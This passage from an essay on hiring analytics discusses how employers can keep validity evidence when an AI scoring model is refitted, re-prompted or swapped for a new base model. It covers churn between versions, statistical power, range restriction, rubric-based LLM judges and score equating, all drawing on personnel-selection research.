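Some churn is an improvement. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) concentrates on negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The call centre can count reversed decisions as soon as it has built a new version, but it can't count the negative flips among them because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Engineers can reduce churn by distillation, training the new model partly to reproduce the old one's predictions. Too much distillation prevents the new model from learning from new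 data, and in hiring it would also pass old mistakes on to each successor.

A precaution that takes less work is to find the decisions most likely to flip when the model is retrained. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes training one extra model on a random resample of the data and checking where it disagrees with the original. On eight chemistry datasets, these disagreements were a better predictor of which results retraining would flip than the original model's uncertainty. The method may not work as well on interview scores, but the call centre could refit its formula on a resample in minutes, and a recruiter could read the answers of anyone whose result changed.

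### Changes to the prompt or the base model

Scores can also change without any retraining. Roy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a prompt's wording and layout affected a language model's output, and they found that the form of the reply also affects it. They started with résumés that met every requirement for a job, then removed or added qualifications. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions of the résumé every time.

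The models also had to pick the better of two résumés. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Switching the reply from a score to a yes or no, or changing the order in which the software presents applicants, is therefore a large change, even though it takes only a small edit.

Some evidence suggests that employers need not worry too much about the wording of prompts. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of résumés for real job advertisements so that one applicant in each pair had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. They asked nine models to choose the better applicant or decline to choose, and three variations of the prompts gave similar results. These results are reassuring about average accuracy, but an employer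 should also compare individual decisions.

The differences between models were much larger. When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models that Castleman and colleagues tested picked the better applicant in 44 to 93 per cent of pairs. Larger and newer models generally did better, but Llama 3.3 70B picked correctly in only 44 to 50 per cent of these pairs, against 64 to 67 per cent for the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the larger model's failures were refusals to choose, while the smaller one more often chose the wrong person. A company that upgraded from the smaller model to the larger would probably have made fewer bad selections, but its recruiters would have had to settle many more pairs themselves.

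Roy and colleagues found that the models differed in their scoring scales as well as their accuracy. The score that best separated a model's own yes decisions from its no decisions was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. An employer that changes its base model but keeps its cutoff at 70 may therefore be applying quite a different standard. The models also varied in how often they detected that a required qualification was missing, from 26 to 87 per cent of the time.

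Successive models from one provider can disagree too, and by more for some applicants than for others. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) compared the scores that GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 gave to 1,200 statements from applicants to an undergraduate research programme. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged about 2 points or less among applicants to whom GPT-5.2 gave 13 points or more, and 4 or more among those to whom it gave fewer than 10. Such disagreement is a smaller problem for an employer that hires only from the top than for one that uses a model to reject the weakest applicants.

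Studies of interview answers are more mixed. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), where AI models wrote the candidates' answers, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate, while the seven other models recommended even the reference answer only with reservations. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) is more encouraging because GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4 Turbo both agreed closely with human-resources managers who scored the same interview transcripts. But both models are old, and the managers scored qualities such as fluency and politeness rather than later performance at work.

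### When the provider changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known study of changes in a hosted model. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right about 98 per cent of the time in March and 2 per cent in June. The share of its computer programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

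The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had gone from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no, and it wasn't good at the task on either date, though many readers concluded that it had become less capable. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The programs failed largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code and the researchers did not remove them before running it.

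The critics were right about ability, but the change in behavior would still have caused problems for an employer. A hiring model that switches from mostly answering yes to mostly answering no changes who gets hired, whether or not it was any good before. Extra formatting around a rating could also stop the call centre's formula from reading it. The company can avoid these changes by specifying a dated snapshot of the model, but only until the provider retires it.

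Hosted products also change faster than outside researchers can study them. Gutierrez and Landers (2024), in *How to Survive the AI Revolution in HR*, observe that a platform has often changed by the time an independent team publishes its evaluation. They advise employers to do their own rigorous research before adopting a product. If the product keeps changing, an employer would have to continue that research after adoption.

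### What a validity study covers

Even an employer with good records has to decide what its validation study covers. The most cautious answer is only the version it tested. Tippins's testimony that someone has to document the validity of each version supports this answer, as does section 15's requirement for a complete description. Roy and colleagues similarly treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system rather than of the language model alone, and conclude that employers should validate the model and decision rule together for each job. This view makes sense because a particular version accepts or rejects each applicant. But the evidence about a version arrives after the company has replaced it, and applying this view literally would rule out nearly every update, including one that corrects a known fault.

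An employer could instead try to validate the process that produces each version, meaning the data engineers add, how they train the model and the tests they run before release. Machine-learning developers do something similar in cross-validation, where they train several models on different parts of the data and average the results. The average describes the training method more than any one model. The EU's exemption for changes that a provider planned in advance also relies on a process. Extending the idea to validity studies is an inference from these practices, not advice from SIOP. The main advantage is that every quarter's hires would add to a single study.

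But each applicant is scored by a single version, not by the average. Suppose the process produces three versions with r = .35 and one with r = .15. The average is .30, the same as for version A. In the quarter that uses the weakest version, about 23 of the 37 or 38 people hired would do better than the median applicant, compared with about 28 in each of the other quarters. An applicant rejected by the weakest version could fairly object that the other three were not used to score her.

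SIOP's *Principles* support a different answer, that the evidence is about what a score means. If a 74 from version B supports the same conclusion about an applicant as a 74 from version A, much of the evidence for A still applies. Exam boards rely on this when they set new questions every year. The objection is that many machine-learned scores have no meaning apart from their predictions. Engineers fitted the call centre's formula to past employees' records, so a 74 means little more than that the applicant should do well at work. To show that a 74 means the same under B, the company would have to do the study it hoped to avoid and show that B predicts performance as well as A did.

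The fixed version is still the right unit for keeping records and for defending a decision about a particular applicant. The meaning of the score is more useful for judging how much new evidence an update needs, as long as the company tests its assumption with data. I would rely on the process only after it had produced several versions that turned out well.

### Sorting the changes

Employers can sort updates into three classes by how much new evidence each one needs. These classes are a practical suggestion; neither SIOP nor a regulator has prescribed them.

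The lightest check is a rescoring check. The company runs the old and new versions on a reference set, a fixed set of past applications that every version scores, and counts how many decisions change, overall and by group. Every update should get at least this check.

An equivalence study compares the two versions more fully. It tests whether they rank people alike and give them similar scores, both overall and in each group, within limits the company set beforehand. If they do, the company can argue that the old validity study still applies to the new version.

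A new validation requires fresh evidence that the scores relate to the job. A company that kept its old recordings can get this evidence without another two-year wait by scoring them again and comparing the results with ratings it already has. Using the call centre's scores to choose team leaders would also require a new validation, even if the software hadn't changed.

An update's class should depend on how much of the path from answer to decision it affects. The number of words or lines edited is a poor guide. If the rescoring check gives a surprising result, the update should move to a heavier class.

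| Change to the call centre's model | Class | Reason | When to do more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly refit of the formula with about 37 new ratings | Rescoring check only | The questions, prompt and language model stay the same | More of the 150 selections change than the company's limit allows |
| Cutoff moves from 70 to 68 | Rescoring check only | The scores don't change, though the company must justify the new cutoff and check its effect on each group | The company also starts ranking the people who pass |
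| New instruction in the prompt to disregard the length of an answer | Equivalence study | One sentence can affect all six ratings | The two versions rank applicants very differently |
| New transcription tool | Equivalence study | The model receives different text, and some accents may be affected more than others | Scores shift markedly for speakers with a particular accent |
| New base model | New validation | A different model rates every answer, and models differ in both accuracy and scale | The new model also comes with new interview questions, which need their own job analysis |

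## Testing whether a new version still predicts job performance

A new base model requires new evidence that scores relate to the job. The most direct evidence comes from a criterion-related study of the new version, which an employer can run on applicants or current staff.

### Predictive and concurrent studies

In a predictive study, such as the call centre's study of version A, the employer analyses the job to decide which outcome matters and how supervisors should rate it. The employer then tests applicants, hires without using their scores, and waits for ratings from supervisors who have not seen the scores.

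Hiding the scores from recruiters and supervisors protects the result. If the call centre's recruiters had used the scores, the company would have hired mostly high scorers and learned little about how others perform. If supervisors had seen them, a high score could have influenced the rating, and the correlation would partly reflect the supervisors' faith in the test. The Uniform Guidelines require safeguards against such influence on ratings. Under the Guidelines, the people in the study should also represent, as far as feasible, the candidates normally available for the job.

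In a concurrent study, the employer tests people who already work for it and compares their scores with their current performance. The call centre could record 300 agents answering the six interview questions, score the answers with version B, and collect supervisors' ratings in the same month. This might take six weeks instead of two years. The interviews would take each agent off the phones for half an hour, or 150 hours in total, but later versions could score the same recordings.

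The drawback of testing current employees is that they differ from applicants. They have learned the job, some of the weakest have left, and they have less reason to rehearse or exaggerate because no job offer depends on their answers. The 1926 handbook *Employment Psychology* favoured testing new hires, mainly because the firm's training could not yet have affected their scores.

Job experience may matter less than this suggests. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, studied a questionnaire about background, work habits and self-image that first-line supervisors in 79 organisations had completed. The average correlation between scores and performance, after statistical corrections, was .31 among supervisors with three years' experience or less and .33 among all supervisors. If people scored well because of what they had learned on the job,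 the first figure should have been much lower, because experience varied less in that group. But everyone in the study already had the job, so it could not show whether applicants distort their answers more than employees do. Such distortion is probably a bigger worry than job experience for recorded interviews, which applicants can now rehearse with AI tools.

### How many people a study needs

Under the Uniform Guidelines, a procedure generally counts as related to a criterion if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. This means chance alone would produce a correlation that large no more than one time in twenty. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but a procedure is subject to close review if it has a large adverse impact and only a low correlation from a large study.

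A true correlation of .30 will not reach significance in every sample. Researchers commonly plan for an 80 per cent chance that it will, and they call this chance the study's power. The number of people they need is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh r)² + 3.

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from 80 per cent power. The function atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, puts correlations on a scale where sampling error is about the same size whatever the value of r. The study needs 85 people for r = .30, where atanh r is 0.31, and 194 for r = .20.

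With about 38 hires in a quarter, the call centre has only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of r = .30, and the last of those hires' ratings arrive four versions later.

Significance is also a low bar. It indicates that B predicts better than chance, whereas the company wants to know whether B predicts as well as A. Suppose the update reduced r from .30 to .20. To detect that drop by comparing one group of people scored by A with another scored by B, the company would need

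n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / (atanh .30 − atanh .20))² + 3,

or about 1,380 people per version. At 150 hires a year, that means nine years with A and another nine with B. A retailer that hires 1,400 people a quarter would have enough of them, but it would still have to wait a year for their ratings.

### Rescoring past hires

The main alternative is to rescore the recordings of people the company hired earlier. Each person then has a score from A, a score from B and one rating. The company correlates each version's scores with the ratings and tests the difference between the two correlations.

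Comparing the two correlations in the same group takes far fewer people than comparing them across separate groups. An unusual group of hires or an erratic supervisor can raise or lower a correlation by chance, but in the same group this affects both correlations in much the same way, so the effects largely cancel out in the comparison. If the scores from A and B correlate at .80, about 295 people are enough to detect a drop from .30 to .20 with 80 per cent power. If they correlate at .90, about 150 are enough.

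Rescoring old recordings also avoids a timing problem seen in US military testing, because both versions score the same answers. Some research found that recruits' scores from a second sitting of the aptitude battery predicted success better than those from the first. The recruits might have changed between sittings, or the second sitting might have measured them more accurately. Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996), in *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting*, reviewed the evidence and found that it didn't clearly favour either explanation. An employer would face the same problem if it compared A's scores from the original interviews with B's scores from new interviews a year later.

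Version A's study included 150 people. If the two versions' scores correlate at .80, a comparison in that group has about an even chance of detecting a drop in the correlation with job performance from .30 to .20. Even if the two versions' correlations with performance were identical in the sample, the true difference could plausibly be as much as .10 in either direction. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that B is as good as A. The company should report the whole range of plausible differences, and it needs a separate rule to stop small losses from adding up over successive updates.

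A more serious problem is that B may already have been fitted to the people in the comparison, since the engineers could easily include the 150 in a quarterly refit. Even if the six answer ratings had nothing to do with performance, a formula that weights them, fitted to 150 people's records, would show an average correlation of about .19 with those same people's performance. Fitted to 37 people, it would show about .39, which looks better than version A. The Uniform Guidelines warn that statistical weights computed in one sample tend to inflate validity by chance, and suggest a large sample or cross-validation as a safeguard.

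In cross-validation, the engineers score each person with a formula fitted to other people. This tests the fitting method rather than the exact formula that goes live. To test the live formula, the company can permanently keep some hires out of the training data, but if it holds back all 150 people from version A's study, the engineers lose a full year of hires to train on.

People can also overfit a prompt, though they rarely think of editing one as training. Suppose an engineer writes ten prompts, each with a true r of .30, whose scores correlate with each other at .80. On average, the highest of the ten correlations observed in the 150 hires would be about .35. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, observe that data scientists routinely try many algorithms and keep the one that performs best. Psychologists may see this as cherry-picking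 even when the developers cross-validate, so Campion and Campion advise researchers to explain their choice. A company that picks a prompt this way should test it on people whose data it did not use to make the choice.

The comparison also has to use job performance, because a fine-tuned model that reproduced recruiters' grades perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. Recruiters' grades are plentiful and available immediately, and Campion and Campion accept that agreement with them is useful when the aim is to save recruiters' time. But they regard predicting job performance as usually the more important goal.

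### The applicants nobody hired

Rescoring past hires is always limited because the company has no performance ratings for the applicants it rejected. If A and B agree on about 80 of their 150 picks, as in the earlier example, a company that hired with A has no ratings for the other 70 people on B's list, whose chances of being hired the update would change most.

All of the call centre's hires scored 70 or more, so their scores vary little. This narrow spread, which psychologists call range restriction, makes it harder to see whether scores are related to performance. If the company hires the top 7.5 per cent, a version with r = .30 among all applicants will show a correlation of only about .12 among the hires. Detecting a correlation of .12 with 80 per cent power takes more than 500 people, or over three years of hiring. With a single quarter's 38 hires, the power is about 11 per cent.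 The earlier figure of 45 per cent applies only if the company hires without using the scores, as it did in version A's study.

The standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

U is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of the hires' scores. If the applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the hires' scores have one of 3.9, U is 2.56, and an observed correlation of .12 becomes .30.

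This correction relies on assumptions that data from hires alone cannot confirm. The relation between scores and performance must follow the same straight line among rejected applicants as among hires, with the same scatter around it. Hiring decisions must also have been based on the scores, so the correction can be wrong if recruiters often overruled them. The correction also magnifies sampling error, as Rothstein and colleagues explain in an appendix on estimating that error. With 38 hires and an observed r of .12, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.21 to .42. After correction it runs from about −.48 to .77, a range that includes both harmful models and implausibly good ones.

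Range restriction can also make a new version look better than it is. When people are hired on their version A scores, those scores are closer together than the scores any other version would give them. Suppose a new base model and A each correlate .30 with job performance among all applicants, and their scores correlate .50 with each other. Among people hired with A, the new model's scores would correlate about .20 with performance, and A's would correlate .12. A manager comparing those figures would probably approve the change as a large improvement.

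A fair comparison has to correct both correlations. The new version's correlation needs a different formula, which accounts for how closely its scores follow version A's among all applicants. The call centre can measure this by running both versions on everyone who applied, including the people it rejected. It could also use the 150 people from version A's original study. Recruiters chose them without seeing the scores, so they are more valuable for testing than a later group of the same size.

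Psychologists disagree about how large these corrections should be. Many older studies did not report the spread of applicants' scores, so researchers who combined them had to assume a value. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that this practice had inflated estimates of validity for decades. They objected that researchers had used corrections suited to predictive studies on concurrent studies, in which employers had often not used the test to hire the people in the sample. They also objected to using the spread of scores in the national workforce in place of the spread among applicants for a particular job. They estimated the validity of general cognitive ability tests at .31, well below the .51 that the field had cited for years.

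Critics reply that a 1989 National Academy of Sciences report had already discussed the choice of comparison group. They add that applicants for one job vary only slightly less than the workforce as a whole, and that predictive and concurrent studies produce similar correlations before any correction. These points don't show that a typical correction is right for a particular employer, which matters more here.

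Rothstein and colleagues found that the spread of questionnaire scores was almost the same among nearly 18,000 candidates for promotion (standard deviation 4.72) and supervisors already in post (4.68), so correcting for the difference had little effect. The average correlation across organisations rose from .30 to .36 after correction, almost entirely because they also corrected for disagreement between the people who rated performance. An employer that scores every applicant by software can measure U in the same way instead of assuming a value. It should also report the uncorrected correlation, and it should not compare a corrected figure for one version with an uncorrected figure for another.

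### How long an old study stays useful

Employers can rarely run a full study of each version, so they rely on older studies, and there is some evidence about how quickly those go out of date. The closest precedent for a machine-learned hiring model is biodata, a scored questionnaire about an applicant's background. *Biodata* (Van Rijn, 1992) explains that most of these questionnaires have no predetermined right answers. Researchers compare how successful and unsuccessful employees answered, then award points for the answers that distinguish the two groups. Engineers do much the same when they fit a model to past employees' records.

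One biodata questionnaire lost almost all its predictive value in five years, as its correlation fell from .74 to .07. Van Rijn attributes these figures to a 1971 book by England, but they probably come from Paul Wernimont's 1962 study of office staff. Some of the fall may have occurred because the first figure was inflated. A correlation of .74 is extraordinarily high for a hiring test, and van Rijn notes that biodata scoring can pick up answers that happen to work only in the original group.

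Van Rijn contrasts this with a 1978 study by Brown, in which a biodata questionnaire still predicted success after 38 years. Brown attributed this to the large samples used to develop the scoring, the secrecy of the scoring key and staff who kept the questions current. Because the scoring method lasted partly through this maintenance of the questionnaire, the study isn't evidence that an employer can leave a model alone.

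The questionnaire that Rothstein and colleagues studied also still predicted performance years after its development began. Its developers started in 1974 with 128 biographical questions and tested them on more than 10,000 supervisors in 39 organisations. They kept only the 41 questions that worked in all five groups they tested. Supervisors in other organisations completed the questionnaire as late as 1985, and their scores still correlated with ratings of their performance. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that the same methods may make a questionnaire work across organisations and keep it working over time, but they did not directly test its stability over time.

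Researchers also disagree about whether a single set of scores predicts early performance better than later performance. In *Adding a Dimension*, Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) collected 54 series of correlations between people's scores on ability tests and their later performance, measured at least three times. The correlation fell over time in 44 of the series. The average fall from the first measurement to the last was .15. In the 14 series with enough data to correct for both range restriction and unreliable measurement, the median fall was .29.

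The corrections were important because Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander had argued in 1985 that such falls were statistical artefacts. If performance varies less as people gain experience, or if later measurements are less reliable, the correlation will fall even though the test is as good as before. Hulin and colleagues found that correcting for these effects usually made the fall larger. However, none of the studies with a rising correlation reported the data needed to correct it, so the corrected results exclude the studies that least fit Hulin and colleagues' argument.

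Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications for Personnel Selection of Apparent Declines in Predictive Validities over Time*, replied that few of the studies had compared a predictor with a criterion in a real setting. This is a strong objection to applying the numbers to hiring. The series lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years, and some measured simple laboratory skills such as following a moving target. Peterson and colleagues later concluded that there was much evidence of decay, but that researchers disagreed about how credible it was and what it meant.

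The direction of the effect is more useful to an employer than its size. A correlation with performance in the first few weeks may well overstate the correlation a year later. But a falling correlation among hires doesn't necessarily mean that the company is choosing worse people. One explanation Hulin and colleagues discuss is that weaker members of a group work harder to catch up while stronger ones ease off. Scores would then predict differences within the group less well, even if the group still did better than the rejected applicants would have.

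### Getting better evidence, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to update less often. If the call centre kept each version for a year, it would have 150 hires per version, and the last of their ratings would arrive at the end of the next version's year instead of four versions later. Because of range restriction, it would still have only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting that a version with r = .30 predicts performance. Known faults, such as a transcription tool that mishears a regional accent, would also remain for longer. To limit this, the company could fix urgent faults at once and save optional changes, such as a better-performing base model, for the annual update.

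Employers that use the same product can also pool their data. Ten call centres like this one would hire about 375 people a quarter. Van Rijn recommends that public employers with similar occupations combine their resources, because developing and checking a biodata key generally takes 400 to 1,000 people. The Uniform Guidelines allow an employer to group jobs that have substantially the same major work behaviours. An employer that combines samples should check that people did comparable work for comparable lengths of time, or allow for the differences in the analysis.

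The members of a pool have to use the same version at the same time and rate performance in the same way, so each gives up some control over its own updates. A shared scoring key may also predict less accurately at a given organisation than a key built for that organisation, a question Rothstein and colleagues left open. A good average can also hide a poor result at one member. Rothstein and colleagues found an average corrected correlation of .36, but expected it to be below .26 in one in ten organisations.

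Pooled evidence also carries some legal risk. *Test Development and Use* warns that courts do not always accept validity evidence from other jobs. In *Bernard v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1989), the court rejected the argument that results from two positions showed the same tests would suit other jobs in the company. An employer in a pool therefore needs its own job analysis. Pooling supplies more people but does not shorten the year's wait for ratings.

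Early outcomes shorten the wait. If new agents take a six-week training course, the company would have training scores for everyone hired with version B by the middle of August, halfway through version C's quarter. It could also use error rates, lateness or absences from the first three months, which would help with monitoring between updates. The Uniform Guidelines allow an employer to use such measures without a full job analysis if it can show that they are important in its setting. For training scores, it must show either that the course covers important parts of the job or that success in training is related to job performance.

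The drawback is that the model may predict the early outcome for reasons that have little to do with the job. A fluent talker could do well in both the interview and the classroom and still be poor at calming an angry customer. Suppose scores correlate with training results at .40, and training results correlate with supervisors' ratings at .50. If the scores predict later performance only through what people learn in training, their correlation with the ratings is .40 × .50, or .20. The findings of Hulin and colleagues are another reason for caution. The company should keep collecting the twelve-month ratings and check whether the versions that predicted early outcomes well also predicted these ratings well.

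To learn how people the model would reject perform on the job, the company has to hire some of them, which none of these remedies involves. It could reserve 15 of its 150 places each year for applicants chosen at random from those who scored between 65 and 70, just below the cutoff. On the same assumptions as before, it would then make about one fewer good hire a year. The results would show whether people just below the cutoff do worse than people just above it, but with only 15 such hires a year, this would take a long time. Range restriction would remain a problem because these applicants' scores are close to those of the other hires, so the correlation among hires would rise only from about .12 to .14.

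Choosing the 15 at random from all qualified applicants would raise the correlation among hires to about .23 and cut the number of people needed to detect it from more than 500 to about 150, which is one year's hiring. But it would also mean about three fewer good hires a year, and the result would depend so heavily on those 15 people that a few unusual cases could distort it.

The Uniform Guidelines do not require employers to hire anyone just for a study, and some managers will refuse to do it. A manager may have to explain to a high scorer why someone with a lower score got the job, and some of the people hired at random will struggle in a job they might not otherwise have been offered. These drawbacks could rule the method out for safety-critical work. They seem modest for the call centre, since it would lose about eleven good hires a year if an update reduced r from .30 to .20, and it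 might never detect the drop without performance data from some low scorers.

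## Carrying content evidence, construct evidence and score scales to a new version

When version B is ready, nobody has yet rated any agents hired with it. The call centre has an analysis of the agents' work, experts' opinions of the six interview questions, perhaps some evidence about what the scores measure, and the study of version A. Evidence about what the update didn't change still applies, but the call centre has to recheck anything that depends on how the software turns answers into scores.

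### The questions and the scoring

In an interview, both the questions and the standard for judging the answers have to match the job. Suppose experienced customer service agents have approved a question in which the applicant replies to a recording of a customer disputing a bill. A new base model doesn't change the question, so their approval holds until the job changes. But their approval doesn't cover the scoring, and a model could give its highest marks to whoever talks longest.

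Under section 14C of the Uniform Guidelines, the behaviour applicants show in a test should be a representative sample of behaviour on the job, and the setting and complexity of the task should closely resemble the work. A spoken reply to an angry customer meets that standard better than an answer to "Describe a time you stayed calm", which only describes behaviour. Such simulations are practical on a large scale. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* describes one in which a machine scored the spoken answers of 3,174 recent hires at a technology company.

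Content evidence alone cannot support a claim about a trait or mental process. The Guidelines' examples include personality, common sense, judgement and leadership. If an update turns a score for explaining bills into a score for patience, the old content study doesn't cover the new score. An employer that ranks applicants must also show that higher scores are likely to mean better job performance.

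Tippins objected to content studies of machine-learned models because experts, who can review six questions in a morning, can't review a formula that uses thousands of features, such as word counts and the lengths of pauses. A written rubric applied by a language model seems to solve this. For the disputed bill, the criteria might be that the applicant explains the charge, checks that the customer has understood, and offers a next step. Experts can judge whether each criterion matters in the job, and the rubric's text stays the same when the base model changes.

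### Whether a fixed rubric gives fixed scores

Different models can give very different marks using the same rubric. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale, using one rubric. The models' average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. Yet they all ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations of .47 to .56 with the human marks. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the average mark shifted by 19 to 133 points, with the largest shift when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5.

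A model's explanations can look sound even when its scores are useless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. Yet its comments were specific to each proposal, and when it only had to list defects, it distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor did. An expert reading a sample of its comments would probably have approved the update. The model's scores still distinguished good computer code from bad, so a vendor's tests on other material would not have revealed the fault.

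A model may also score every line of the rubric from one overall impression, a halo effect that human raters show too. Rating each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect in Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models. An employer that relies on experts' approval of each line should probably have the model rate each line separately, though this takes more requests.

Another option is to make the model show its evidence. In Alsayed (2026), *When AI Should Not Decide*, a language model labelled each criterion as demonstrated, contradicted or not addressed, and quoted the applicant's words. On 216 invented answers for software, customer-support and operations jobs, this method produced a decision in 93 per cent of cases, and 4.5 per cent of those decisions disagreed with the reference. Simple scoring from 1 to 4 produced decisions in only 71 per cent of cases, with 2 per cent disagreement.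 Alsayed then had software check that each quotation occurred in the answer, and withheld a decision unless three wordings of the same answer got the same result. The check on wording withheld 11 more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. AI helped to produce the reference decisions, so these figures don't measure accuracy. An employer can still have an expert read the quotations to see what the model relied on and judge whether it supports the score.

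A fixed rubric therefore preserves the experts' review of the standard, but the employer has to test how each new version applies that standard. It can do this directly by editing recorded answers. If it removes the sentence in which an applicant checks that the customer has understood, the score for that line of the rubric should fall and the other scores should barely change. Castleman and colleagues used the same principle for their résumé pairs and can write new pairs for each test, so that no model has seen them in training.

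### Repeating the checks on a trait

If the call centre claims that its scores measure patience, it can within weeks repeat the correlations between the scores and measures of patience and other traits. It can also check whether the scores agree with the ratings that trained people give the same answers.

Suppose version A's scores correlated .45 with a patience questionnaire and .15 with a talkativeness questionnaire, and version B's correlate .44 and .35. B measures patience about as well as A, but it also rewards talking. If 300 applicants complete both questionnaires, each correlation has a standard error of about .05, so the rise from .15 to .35 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company can collect these data quickly because it gets 500 applicants a quarter and doesn't have to wait for any of them to start work. Including rejected applicants also avoids range restriction. The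 main weakness is that applicants may exaggerate their patience on the questionnaire.

Louis Hickman and colleagues carried out checks of this kind in 2022, before employers had capable language models. They built models to estimate personality from 1,073 mock video interviews in three samples, and tested each model on the samples it had not seen. Models trained on interviewers' ratings generally kept the expected relations with measures of the same trait and of other traits. Models trained on self-reports showed little evidence of reliability or validity. The training target therefore mattered a great deal, and a vendor can change it in an update without changing the interview.

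In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff and colleagues (2024) tested models that score job competencies. The average correlation was .66 for matching competencies and .58 for different ones. Because this gap is so small, an update could leave the first correlation unchanged while the scores stopped distinguishing one competency from another, so the employer needs to recheck both correlations.

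Language models can score personality without training on past interviews. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* reports that their scores for interviews conducted by a chatbot showed some ability to predict work-related outcomes beyond people's own personality ratings. Short answers with little detail limited accuracy, so new questions that draw briefer replies could weaken the evidence for the scores even if the model stays the same.

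Agreement with trained raters is harder to judge because the raters disagree with one another. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of practice, their agreement was between .45 and .64, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

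*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. Nine models repeatedly rated ten answers to behavioural interview questions on a five-point scale, and 77 per cent of the ratings were "Leaning Hire". Reliability across repeated ratings ranged from .16 to .85. The rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro had a correlation of only .25, while those from one pair of models from different companies reached .87. The test was narrow, however, because it used only popular sample answers, each to a different question, and had no human ratings for comparison. Real applicants give some terrible answers, which would probably spread out the scores and make the models look more consistent. The low correlation within one product line is still a good reason to repeat the checks even when the new model has nearly the same name.

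### Borrowing version A's study

Under section 14D of the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that relies on patience scores also needs a criterion-related study linking patience to important work behaviour, unless section 7 allows it to use a study done elsewhere.

The agencies wrote section 7, which FindLaw reproduces, for employers that want to use another employer's validity study. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid, and job analyses must show that people in the two jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours. The study should also examine fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant factor in the borrower's labour market. If it doesn't, the borrower may still use it for the time being if it can't feasibly examine fairness itself. The borrower can't rely on the study if other variables are likely to affect validity significantly.

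An employer that wants version A's study to support version B can use these conditions as a checklist. The job condition is the easiest to meet, unless the agents' work has changed since A's study. The validity condition depends on how good that study was. The fairness condition is a problem for a company with 150 people in its study, since some groups will have only a handful of members.

The comparison fails because section 7 relies on the procedure staying the same when the employer and workforce differ. Here the procedure changes, although the employer and job do not. A new base model also looks very much like a variable likely to affect validity. If it is one, an employer that followed section 7 strictly would have to either run its own study or remove or otherwise justify any adverse impact.

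But an employer that borrows from its own earlier version can measure the difference by running both versions on the same recordings. If the two sets of scores correlate at ρ, then

B's r = ρ × A's r + √(1 − ρ²) × c,

where c is the correlation between job performance and the part of B's scores that A's scores don't predict. Suppose A's r is .30 and ρ is .90. If the new part of B's scores is unrelated to performance, c is 0 and B's r is .27. If c is .15, B's r is .34, and if c is −.15, it is .20. The company can't learn c without job ratings.

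With ρ = .99, the same values of c give a range of only .28 to .32, compared with .15 to .33 when ρ = .80. Relying on A's study is therefore reasonable for a refit that barely changes anyone's score. It is much harder to justify for a new base model, even one whose scores look similar on a chart.

### How exam boards keep a scale steady

Exam boards write new questions for every sitting, but candidates expect a 600 in June to mean the same as a 600 in November. Boards therefore use equating, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between forms of the test. If November's average is higher, either the candidates were better or the test was easier. To find out which, boards include anchor items, which are questions that appear in both forms. If both groups do equally well on the anchors, the rest of the November test was easier, and the board adjusts for that.

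Written answers complicate this because the markers can change too. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test* (Liao) found large equating errors when the anchor included written answers and the old answers kept their original marks. Having the new markers rescore the old answers remedied this, and one marker did about as well as two. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes the same practice, called trend scoring, as a way to check whether markers have drifted.

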